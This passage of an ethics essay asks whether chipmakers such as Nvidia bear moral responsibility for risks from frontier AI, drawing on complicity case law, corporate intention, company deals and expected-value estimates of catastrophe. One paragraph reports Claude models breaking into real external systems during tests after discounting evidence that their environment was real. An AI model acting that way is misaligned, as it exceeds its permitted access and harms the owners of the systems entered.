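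Dutch criminal law counts it as a form of intention when someone consciously accepts a considerable chance that a result will follow, so the prosecution didn't have to prove that van Anraat wanted anyone to die. This form of intention covers many effects that count as merely foreseen under the doctrine of double effect. But the judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because the evidence didn't establish that he knew the regime meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

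A chipmaker that supplies a reckless developer comes closer to meeting the Dutch standard than the American or English one, because under Dutch law the seller need not be certain of the result. The chance of that result must still be considerable, and the Dutch Supreme Court has refused to let the meaning of "considerable" vary with the gravity of the result. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing millions of people would probably not be enough.

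The wording of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is closer to Hand's. It covers people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", including those who provide the means. On a strict reading, a trader like van Anraat might escape liability because his purpose was to make money.

The wording can also be read another way, because it refers to a purpose of facilitating the crime, not a wish that the crime take place. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre makes much the same distinction about a reluctant midwife, who intends to enable an abortion that she would rather not happen. If a trader delivers a chemical that he knows the buyer wants for mustard gas, one lawyer can argue that he intended to enable the making of mustard gas, and another that he intended only to deliver a solvent. The treaty doesn't solve this closeness problem.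 A separate clause avoids it for crimes by a group acting with a common purpose, because the clause also covers people who intentionally contribute while knowing that the group intends the crime.

### Recent American decisions

In the last few years the US Supreme Court has repeatedly protected businesses that sell to the general public. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a victim of an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies. They argued that ISIS supporters used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of the material.

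The justices unanimously rejected the claim. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices read "aids and abets" as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation", and worried that a looser test would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. The U.S. Supreme Court later said of the case that the companies had at most "stood back and watched".

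The Court applied the same reasoning in Smith & Wesson. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves broken the law by aiding and abetting the dealers. All nine justices held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this.

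Mexico mainly alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico didn't name any of the corrupt dealers. The Court concluded that the manufacturers knew only that some unidentified dealers routinely broke the law, and it described their attitude as indifference. It added that even knowingly supplying a corrupt dealer might not by itself be aiding and abetting.

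Mexico also pointed to a Colt pistol with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, which it said was meant to attract the cartels. The Court answered that such guns may also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. This reasoning is sensible because an advertisement that would work just as well on lawful customers is weak evidence that the seller wants criminal ones, even if criminals like it.

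In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed a different kind of liability, for helping people infringe copyright. Sony and other copyright holders had sued Cox, an internet provider, for failing to cut off customers who illegally downloaded their works. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). All nine ruled for Cox, but two wrote separately and agreed only with the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

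Under the Cox rule, courts can still infer intention from two of the signs in the older cases, promotion and the lack of a lawful use, but not from price or volume alone. The rule applies to copyright and not to crime. If a court extended the same approach to accelerators, a chipmaker selling standard chips would face little risk of liability, but one that designed a system around an unlawful project could still be liable.

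The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) involved a system of that sort, if the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The plaintiffs belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, and they say China used Cisco's technology to find and torture its members. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, they allege that Cisco competed hard for the contract and that its brochures advertised its products as useful in the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in California then allegedly built software that recognised patterns of Falun Gong activity online.

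Those facts would put Cisco in a much worse position than Lauria. Recognising Falun Gong members would have been a selling point of the product, so Cisco could hardly describe it as a side effect. Cisco could still argue that torture was a further step it didn't intend. That argument wouldn't help much on Grisez's account, because a company that intends a tool of persecution to work already shares a bad intention with the persecutor.

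Cisco won at the Supreme Court in June 2026 without any ruling on its intent. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the 1789 Alien Tort Statute, because that is a job for Congress. The Court also held, with only Sotomayor dissenting on this point, that a 1991 statute on torture does not allow suits for aiding and abetting it. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether a supplier of torturers is liable for knowingly helping them or only if helping them was its purpose. No court has tried the allegations.

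### Why the courts cannot settle the moral question

We can infer almost nothing from Cisco's victory about whether its sales were right, because the majority was deciding who has the power to create a right to sue. Smith & Wesson is more relevant to intention, but in that case the Court was interpreting a statute that Congress passed to protect gun makers. Courts also have good reasons to avoid rules that would deter honest merchants, but those reasons don't make any particular sale innocent. The justices remarked that responsible gun makers might well restrict how dealers sell their products.

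Under the doctrine of double effect, as in these decisions, merchants don't intend misuse merely because they expect some of it. But the doctrine also requires a proportionate reason for the sale, which courts ruling on complicity often don't consider. Indifference may be a defense to a charge of aiding and abetting, but it didn't excuse the oil merchants in Foot's example, even though they weren't trying to poison anybody.

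Accomplice law also has a gap when a developer recklessly causes a catastrophe. An accomplice must assist someone else's crime, and a developer that trains a dangerous model may not be committing one. Kaiserman illustrates the problem with a man who hands someone a loaded gun and says it contains only blanks. The recipient fires it to frighten a woman and kills her. The man who lied seems more to blame than the shooter, but he can't be an accomplice to murder because the shooter didn't commit murder. English law gets around this by treating the shooter as the liar's instrument. A chipmaker might likewise know of a danger that its customer sincerely doesn't believe in. The chipmaker could then be more at fault than the customer but not be an accomplice, because the customer committed no crime.

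Kaiserman also objects that the law treats a person as either an accomplice or not, however small the help. American courts have convicted someone who held a thief's baby while he stole cash from a register, and someone who brought a bootlegger his lunch. In a survey on the law of homicide in England and Wales, nearly 80% of people thought a murder charge was inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer.

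Kaiserman would abolish accomplice liability and hold people responsible for harm according to how much they culpably contributed to it. This would suit chip sales better than a verdict of guilty or not guilty, since several companies may supply chips for the same training run. But it doesn't measure intention. If two chipmakers were both at fault for supplying a disastrous run, the one whose chips contributed more to the disaster would bear more responsibility, even if only the other had wanted it to happen.

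## What do chip makers know and do about their riskiest customers?

Judges inferred Direct Sales's purpose from its discounts and sales pressure, but it is less clear whose purpose that was. Nvidia, which designs most of the accelerators frontier developers use, has tens of thousands of employees. Some may be eager for a customer's next model, others may dread it, and most have probably never thought about it. Before applying the dependence test to a company like this, we need to know what counts as its plan.

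### How a company can intend something

Peter French (1979), in *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, argued that companies have intentions through their decision procedures. These consist of an organization chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognizing a decision as the corporation's own, including its settled policies. French imagines three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons, such as ambition. But if they vote to join in their official roles, and joining fits the company's policies, French thinks Gulf Oil itself joined intentionally and for its own reasons.

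Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's view can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose a chipmaker's three directors agree to stop supplying a developer if and only if its next training run is dangerous and refusing the order would reduce the danger.

| | Is the run dangerous? | Would refusing help? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
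| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes only on whether to stop, the company keeps selling, but if it votes on each of the two reasons and draws the conclusion from those votes, the company stops, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit argue that a group that wants consistent decisions will sometimes have to accept a conclusion most of its members reject, so we can't determine a company's view just by counting how many members hold it.

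Some philosophers, such as Manuel Velasquez, hold that only the people inside a company can intend anything. That dispute makes little difference here, because contracts and filings are also evidence of what the people who approved a deal were trying to achieve. Lawyers draft these documents partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to anyone's feelings but a better one to how a deal is supposed to make money, which is what we need to know to apply the dependence test.

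A company can still describe its plans in a self-serving way, such as by calling a guarantee for an AI developer's data center "support for construction in Ohio". Monge and Hsieh look at the plan the company actually made. The terms it bargained for are good evidence of that plan. If a chipmaker insists that the building hold only its own chips, it can't plausibly say it was just helping a builder.

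### Choosing not to find out

A seller might also try to keep a harm out of its plan by never asking about it. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately act to avoid confirming it.

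Under the doctrine of double effect, willful blindness doesn't turn a foreseen harm into an intended one. The fryer company kept its lawyer uninformed because it wanted to go on selling fryers, so it intended its own ignorance as a means to sales. But a seller who avoids the facts can't say that the harm was unforeseeable. Because it already suspected the harm, it needs a proportionate reason for going ahead, just as it would if it had asked. Anscombe's remark about unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities has the same implication.

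Outsiders have trouble establishing whether a chipmaker has been willfully blind. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-center company that American investigators suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce and Justice Departments say they began investigating it in 2024 (CNA, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

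Those dates suggest that Nvidia acted fairly quickly once officials asked. They don't show what its staff suspected earlier, or whether anyone avoided checking. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) recounts a later New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. If the report is right, the lawyer's contact with investigators came in August 2025, after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the list, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia knew while it was selling. Most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges as of December 1, 2026.

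The Megaspeed case is about smuggling, but a chipmaker could be willfully blind to a developer's recklessness in much the same way. It might, for example, tell its engineers never to write down their worries about a customer's safety tests.

### What a chipmaker can foresee

Chipmakers can learn from their customers' public statements that frontier AI might be dangerous. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the time, a seller could have dismissed this as speculation about systems far in the future.

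*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

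On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. A news report of staff opinion is weaker evidence than a company's own disclosures, but a supplier that invests in both companies is well placed to ask them about it.

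None of this makes a catastrophe likely. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The models' limited capabilities should reassure a chipmaker less than most people, since its chips help developers train more capable ones.

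Some chipmakers also train AI models themselves, so they cannot plausibly claim that only their customers understand how models behave. Google designs accelerators, trains frontier models on them, and agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of the chips. Nvidia develops its own models, called Nemotron.

What a seller foresaw depends on when it made its decision. It would be unfair to judge a 2025 investment by incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. But a multi-year contract involves many later decisions about deliveries, new financing and engineering help, and the seller should make each one in light of what it has learned since.

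### Paying customers to grow

Nvidia invests in frontier developers as well as selling to them. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). That equals about a fifth of its revenue over those months. Some of the money went to infrastructure financiers and other private companies, but Nvidia says its investments focus partly on "frontier labs", and it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

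James Kisner, an analyst, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating their own demand". Direct Sales also generated demand, but it needed the doctor it supplied to prescribe morphine unlawfully, whereas Nvidia's customers can use its money and chips lawfully. We have to read the terms of particular deals to see what Nvidia needs its customers to do.

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Nvidia put the total at 10 gigawatts or more. By early 2026 the investment had shrunk to a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The original plan would have rewarded OpenAI each time it expanded, which an ordinary shareholding doesn't do.

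In October 2025, AMD, a rival chipmaker, agreed to a deal more like the original plan. The deal gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. AMD wants OpenAI to install more chips, since it is offering part of the company in return. But OpenAI could test every model thoroughly and still earn the shares if it deployed enough chips in time.

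Nvidia's largest commitment to a frontier developer is its August 2026 guarantee of lease and power payments for an affiliate of OpenAI at a site in Pike County, Ohio, which will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia caps the guarantees at $105 billion. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects the first of nine phases to open in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.

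Nvidia tells investors that it makes such deals because it believes AI developers want more computing than they can finance, and that a shortage of land, power or capital could reduce its own revenue. The guarantee is therefore a means of getting a particular developer's data center built and filled with Nvidia chips. Nvidia also needs OpenAI to earn enough from its AI services to keep paying, because otherwise Nvidia may have to pay.

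This is much stronger evidence that Nvidia intends frontier AI work to go ahead than an ordinary sale would be. Nvidia's position resembles that of George, the police officer in Grisez's example who had invested in the clinic he was guarding. The evidence that Nvidia intends training in particular is a little weaker, because developers also use chips to run finished models, and OpenAI might use much of the Ohio site for that. But Nvidia expects demand for both uses, and a developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell.

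The same contract suggests that Nvidia doesn't need OpenAI to be careless. The leases last 20 years, so a few months of extra testing shouldn't ruin the plan. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, Nvidia can take over the lease, have the site put up for sale or look for another tenant, and a cautious one would do just as well. The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating, which would be less likely after a disaster.

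Nvidia depends more heavily on the pace of the whole industry. In one quarter it raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion, and by October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It can cancel or reschedule some of these commitments. But if every frontier developer finished testing each model before training the next, and needed 30% fewer chips as a result, Nvidia might have to pay for memory and factory capacity it couldn't use.

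Nvidia's plan may well rely on developers not all slowing down together, though it could cope if any one of them did. This is the closest its published finances come to showing that it depends on developers moving fast. The plan still doesn't depend on their work being dangerous, because developers who worked safely at the same speed would need just as many chips.

Nvidia also has a financial stake in what cloud companies' users do. It has promised to pay selected AI clouds up to $36 billion for any computing capacity they can't sell to other customers, and in some circumstances it will receive a share of what their customers pay. Nvidia is therefore a little like Uniacke's bartender would be if she earned a commission on every drink. The commission would give her more reason to want people to drink, but it would be the same whether they drove or walked home.

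### Engineers and scarce chips

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The companies also announced that they would adapt Anthropic's models to run quickly and cheaply on Nvidia's chips, and adapt future chips to Anthropic's work. Nvidia calls this a "deep technology partnership".

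Engineers who do this intend Anthropic's models to work well, but according to the public description, this kind of work would be just as useful in a carefully tested training run. Neither company has announced plans to remove safeguards.

Broadcom, another American chipmaker, went further in October 2025 by agreeing to develop accelerators that OpenAI had designed for its own use. A chip made for one buyer is less of a general-purpose good than one anybody can order. Aquinas's remarks about craftsmen imply that Broadcom should judge this project separately from the rest of its business. But OpenAI can use the chip for a safe model as easily as for a dangerous one, so the chip isn't like an idol.

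There is less evidence on how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told investors during a discussion of shortages in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centers weren't ready. That policy favors customers who can build quickly, though not necessarily those who test the least. Nvidia was still reporting supply constraints in August 2026.

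The Ohio guarantee also matters because of Huang's rule. If ready data centers get chips first, a chipmaker that helps a developer build one also helps it move up the queue. Nvidia can therefore favor a frontier developer without giving it formal priority. Doing so would show that Nvidia wanted the developer to expand, but while other buyers were waiting, it would not show that Nvidia needed the developer to rush.

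### China and DeepSeek

American officials worry that Chinese buyers will use advanced chips for military purposes or to overtake American AI developers. The US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and supplier orders it no longer needed.

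The US government later licensed Nvidia to sell small numbers of the more powerful H200 chip to particular Chinese customers. The chips must first go to the United States for inspection, which makes them subject to a 25% tariff that Nvidia has been unable to pass on to its customers. The Chinese government has also restricted purchases. According to secwatch.observer, shipments under the licenses made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter after October.

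Licensed sales don't cover everything that Chinese companies buy. In the July quarter, customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8%. Nvidia classifies sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, so the chips may go elsewhere, and the total includes products other than accelerators. Still, the licensed sales alone would give a misleading picture of how much Nvidia relied on Chinese buyers.

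Nvidia has also given technical help to DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the letter relied on Nvidia documents from 2024. Moolenaar said the documents showed Nvidia's staff helping DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He also said that China's military later used the models. He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, and that Nvidia had treated the company as a legitimate commercial partner.

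If Moolenaar described the documents accurately, Nvidia's engineers intended DeepSeek's training to succeed and cooperated much more closely than a company that only ships chips would. But nothing in his account suggests that military use was part of the plan. Nvidia would have gained as much from the partnership if DeepSeek had served only civilians. Any help Nvidia gave after learning of possible military use would need a stronger reason.

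### Tracking and disabling chips

Some American lawmakers want accelerators to include location checks so that officials can detect smuggling. Others have suggested chips that someone could disable remotely. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, rejected remote controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any built-in kill switch, and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

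This is a serious objection, since a flaw in a remote shutdown system could disable chips in hospitals as well as those held by smugglers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained such features, so even a rumor of them could cost it sales. Reber's argument is weaker against a system that only reports a chip's location.

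In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that customers could choose to install to verify where its chips were. This counts against the suspicion that Nvidia doesn't want to know where its chips end up, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. A better test of Nvidia's motives would be whether it accepted a compulsory version that was just as secure but reduced its sales.

If Nvidia refused such a version, that wouldn't show that it intended smuggling. Its plan would rely on smuggling only if it needed the sales to buyers who couldn't pass a location check. It might refuse simply to avoid the expense of a new system, or to protect its reputation with customers who dislike being watched. Those may be poor reasons, but neither depends on smuggling.

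Nvidia has opposed other rules as well. In 2025 it fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal in Congress that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers in order to serve others. In December 2025 Huang told reporters that separate AI laws in each state would bring the industry to a halt and that he preferred a federal standard.

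Huang's remark comes closest to the example of a chipmaker fighting a bill that requires developers to finish their tests. A company that opposes 50 different sets of rules may sincerely want one good set. This would be easier to believe of Nvidia if it had campaigned for a federal law to slow dangerous training runs. By itself, the remark shows only that Nvidia wants AI development to continue without much delay.

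### What the companies say they want

Nvidia accurately lists scientific computing, robotics, data science and autonomous vehicles among the uses of its products, which supports the view that it sells a general-purpose good. But we learn little from this list about its sales to frontier AI developers. On its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company called rising spending by model builders such as OpenAI and Anthropic a "growth pillar". A chipmaker that tells investors these customers are central to its growth can't treat them as incidental when discussing its responsibility.

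Nvidia also argues that its foreign sales serve the national interest. It says that if the world's developers use American chips, the United States will keep its lead and Chinese chipmakers won't gain the customers they need to catch up. If this is true, it may help justify some sales. It also makes it clearer that Nvidia intends foreign developers to use its chips, because the plan can't work unless they do.

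Huang's views on AI risk differ from those of some of his largest customers. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been saying about AI. He thought developers would make AI safer by working in the open. Five months later Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. This is not odd on French's account, since a company can choose a partner for commercial reasons whatever its chief executive thinks of the partner's opinions. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026, but its investments and guarantees remain in place.

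A chief executive who sincerely thinks a customer's work is safe is less culpable than one who privately expects a disaster. But disagreeing with a warning is different from never having heard it. Nvidia's leaders could foresee that frontier training might go badly wrong, even if they thought this unlikely, and they had an obvious financial reason to think so.

Nvidia's risk disclosures to investors are more informative than its public relations. Nvidia warns that customers could run out of money, that data centers could lack power or permits, and that local people could oppose them or governments restrict them, any of which could spoil its plans. It doesn't warn that sales would fall if AI models turned out to be harmless, and it would be strange if sales did fall for that reason.

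There is also no sign that Nvidia charges extra for danger, as Hughes's courier does on the road to the cabin. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter to October 2026, but a company can earn that much because its chips are scarce and very good. AMD, Broadcom and Google have also been competing to supply frontier developers, so the danger doesn't seem to be keeping other suppliers away.

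Watt's argument requires only that a chipmaker intend a training run that both companies know to be unjustified, not that it want danger. Nvidia's investments and guarantees come close to showing that it intends frontier training in general to go ahead, but they don't show that any particular run is reckless. Some staff in the Axios report apparently think that training should stop, but others think the problem is fixable, and Anthropic has said that it may slow down or hold back. To find out which of them is right about the next run, a chipmaker would have to ask the developer before helping to finance it. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 how the company decides whether to help finance a customer's data center. As Osmonbekov reports, she mentioned the strength of the customer's plans and what the data center would need, but not what the customer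 would train there.

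## Can a small chance of catastrophe be proportionate?

Even if a chipmaker neither wants nor needs a catastrophe, the proportionality condition requires it to have a serious enough reason for accepting whatever chance of catastrophe its sales create. Sellers tend to stress how small that chance is, while critics stress how much the world could lose. Both can be right, so whether the sales are proportionate depends on how one combines a tiny probability with an enormous loss.

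Writers on double effect usually leave it to good judgment whether a small chance of catastrophe is proportionate. An economist would multiply the loss by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefits.

### Judging without a formula

Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse, like Mangan, rely on prudent judgment to decide whether a reason is serious enough. In their chapter of the book edited by Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen, they write that double effect provides "no calculus" for determining when bad effects are out of proportion to the good. They admit that weighing consequences brings an element of utilitarianism into the doctrine, but unlike utilitarians, they would still forbid some acts whatever the consequences.

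During the Second World War, Norwegian resistance fighters sank a ferry carrying heavy water, which people believed was vital for building an atomic bomb, knowing that many civilian passengers would die. They couldn't have calculated the chance that this cargo would lead to a German bomb, but they still had to decide whether stopping the cargo was worth their countrymen's lives. The odds are reversed in a chip sale, where the benefits are fairly certain and the deaths are improbable.

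Judgment of this kind works well at the extremes but less well in between. Nobody should accept a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone for a year's revenue, and chips sold to a hospital could end the world only through a long series of unlikely coincidences. But one in 10,000 and one in 10 million both feel "very unlikely". If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, the first means 820,000 expected deaths and the second means 820.

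### Multiplying the loss by its probability

On the second reading, the expected harm of the sales is Δp × L. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and Δp is the amount by which the sales raise its probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% with the sales and 4.9% without them, Δp is only 0.1 percentage points. The sales are proportionate if Δp × L is less than their expected benefit. (This tests only the proportionality condition. A seller who intends the risk itself would need a stronger justification.)

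Suppose a chipmaker sells 5 million accelerators a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose also that each life is worth $10 million and each accelerator gives the world a net benefit of $30,000, not counting the risk of catastrophe. These figures are invented and don't describe a real company.

The value of a life is the least arbitrary of these numbers. American government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million or more, according to Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not a price for killing somebody. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Using the American figure for everyone is a moral choice, since people in poor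 countries would pay less to avoid the same risk simply because they have less money.

With these inputs, L is $82 quadrillion and the year's benefit is $150 billion. If the sales add 0.1% to the risk, they cause 8.2 million expected deaths, or about 1.6 per chip. The expected loss is $16.4 million per chip, more than 500 times the benefit per chip. If the sales add one in a million to the risk, they cause 8,200 expected deaths, and the expected loss is $16,400 per chip. The sales then pass, because the benefit exceeds the expected loss by $13,600 per chip.

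The sales break even when Δp is about 1.8 in a million, which is the year's benefit divided by L. This figure changes if the benefit or L changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even rise in risk from the year's sales |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 in a million |
| Each chip brings $300,000 of benefit | 18 in a million |
| Each life counts as $1 million | 18 in a million |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 18 in a million |
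| The company sells 10 million chips | 3.7 in a million |
| Counting future people triples the loss | 0.6 in a million |

Selling more chips raises the break-even point only because it increases the total benefit. The extra chips probably add risk too, and the break-even point per chip stays at about one in 2.7 trillion.

Part of this procedure survives Grisez's objection that different goods have no common scale, because one can compare deaths with deaths. At a risk of one in a million, the year's chips would have to save more than 8,200 people, perhaps through medical research, to make up for the expected deaths. A seller that couldn't identify any lives saved would have to argue that convenience or income can outweigh the expected deaths.

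### What experts think the chances are

The verdict now depends mostly on Δp, which nobody has measured. Researchers have asked many people to estimate the total risk, and the estimates vary enormously.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before that event, held at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. People who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, which is a reason to be careful with any survey whose participants chose to take part.

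The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives figures closer to what a seller needs. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

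The gap between the two scenarios is a rough guide to how much danger faster progress adds, and more chips mean faster progress. It is rough because the scenarios might differ in other ways, and because subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median expert's view of the difference.

The definition of catastrophe matters as much as the choice of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. In the worked example, the year's benefit would outweigh a $100 billion loss even if the loss were certain. A critic therefore can't multiply this study's probabilities by 8.2 billion lives.

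Debate hasn't brought the two sides together. For the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, researchers gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.12%. Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. In the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered only about three years, so they are weak evidence about anyone's forecasts for 2100.

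Well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of doom differ just as much. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, though they don't all mean the same thing by doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20% but added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports an estimate for the next decade alone.

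A seller can use these estimates without choosing among them by working out what share of the total risk its sales would have to cause before they stopped breaking even. The table below uses the same invented inputs and treats an existential catastrophe as one that kills everybody. The last row assumes that the catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

| Estimate | Risk | Break-even share of it |
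|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 part in 660 |
| AI researchers' median in 2023 | 5% | 1 part in 27,000 |
| Concerned experts, by 2100 | 20% | 1 part in 110,000 |
| Gap between rapid and slow progress, by 2050 | 4 points | 1 part in 2,200 |

So a chipmaker can't justify its sales just by agreeing with the skeptics. Even on their figure, the sales are disproportionate if they cause more than 1/660 of the danger. A company that supplied a large part of the world's accelerators might well exceed that share, unless other sellers would have replaced it or its chips did far more good than $30,000 each.

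Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This finding is closer to a judgment about proportionality than most estimates of the probability of catastrophe are, because people have to weigh the benefits as well as the risks before deciding that development should slow down.

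### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any probability of it is enough to forbid a sale. A critic might count the ten quadrillion people who could live in the future as well as those alive now. The year's sales would then fail the proportionality test at a risk of 1.5 in a trillion. By that standard, selling the hospital's chips would probably fail too, and so might selling chemistry textbooks.

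A seller can also use a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to justify a sale. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make the expected value favorable. A chipmaker could likewise claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that its chips would save those ten quadrillion future people from some other disaster.

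The double effect tradition seems to leave room for ignoring probabilities below some cutoff. Reichberg and Syse say that people aren't responsible for effects so remote or unlikely that nobody could foresee them. A chipmaker can't put an AI catastrophe in that class when its own customers warn about one.

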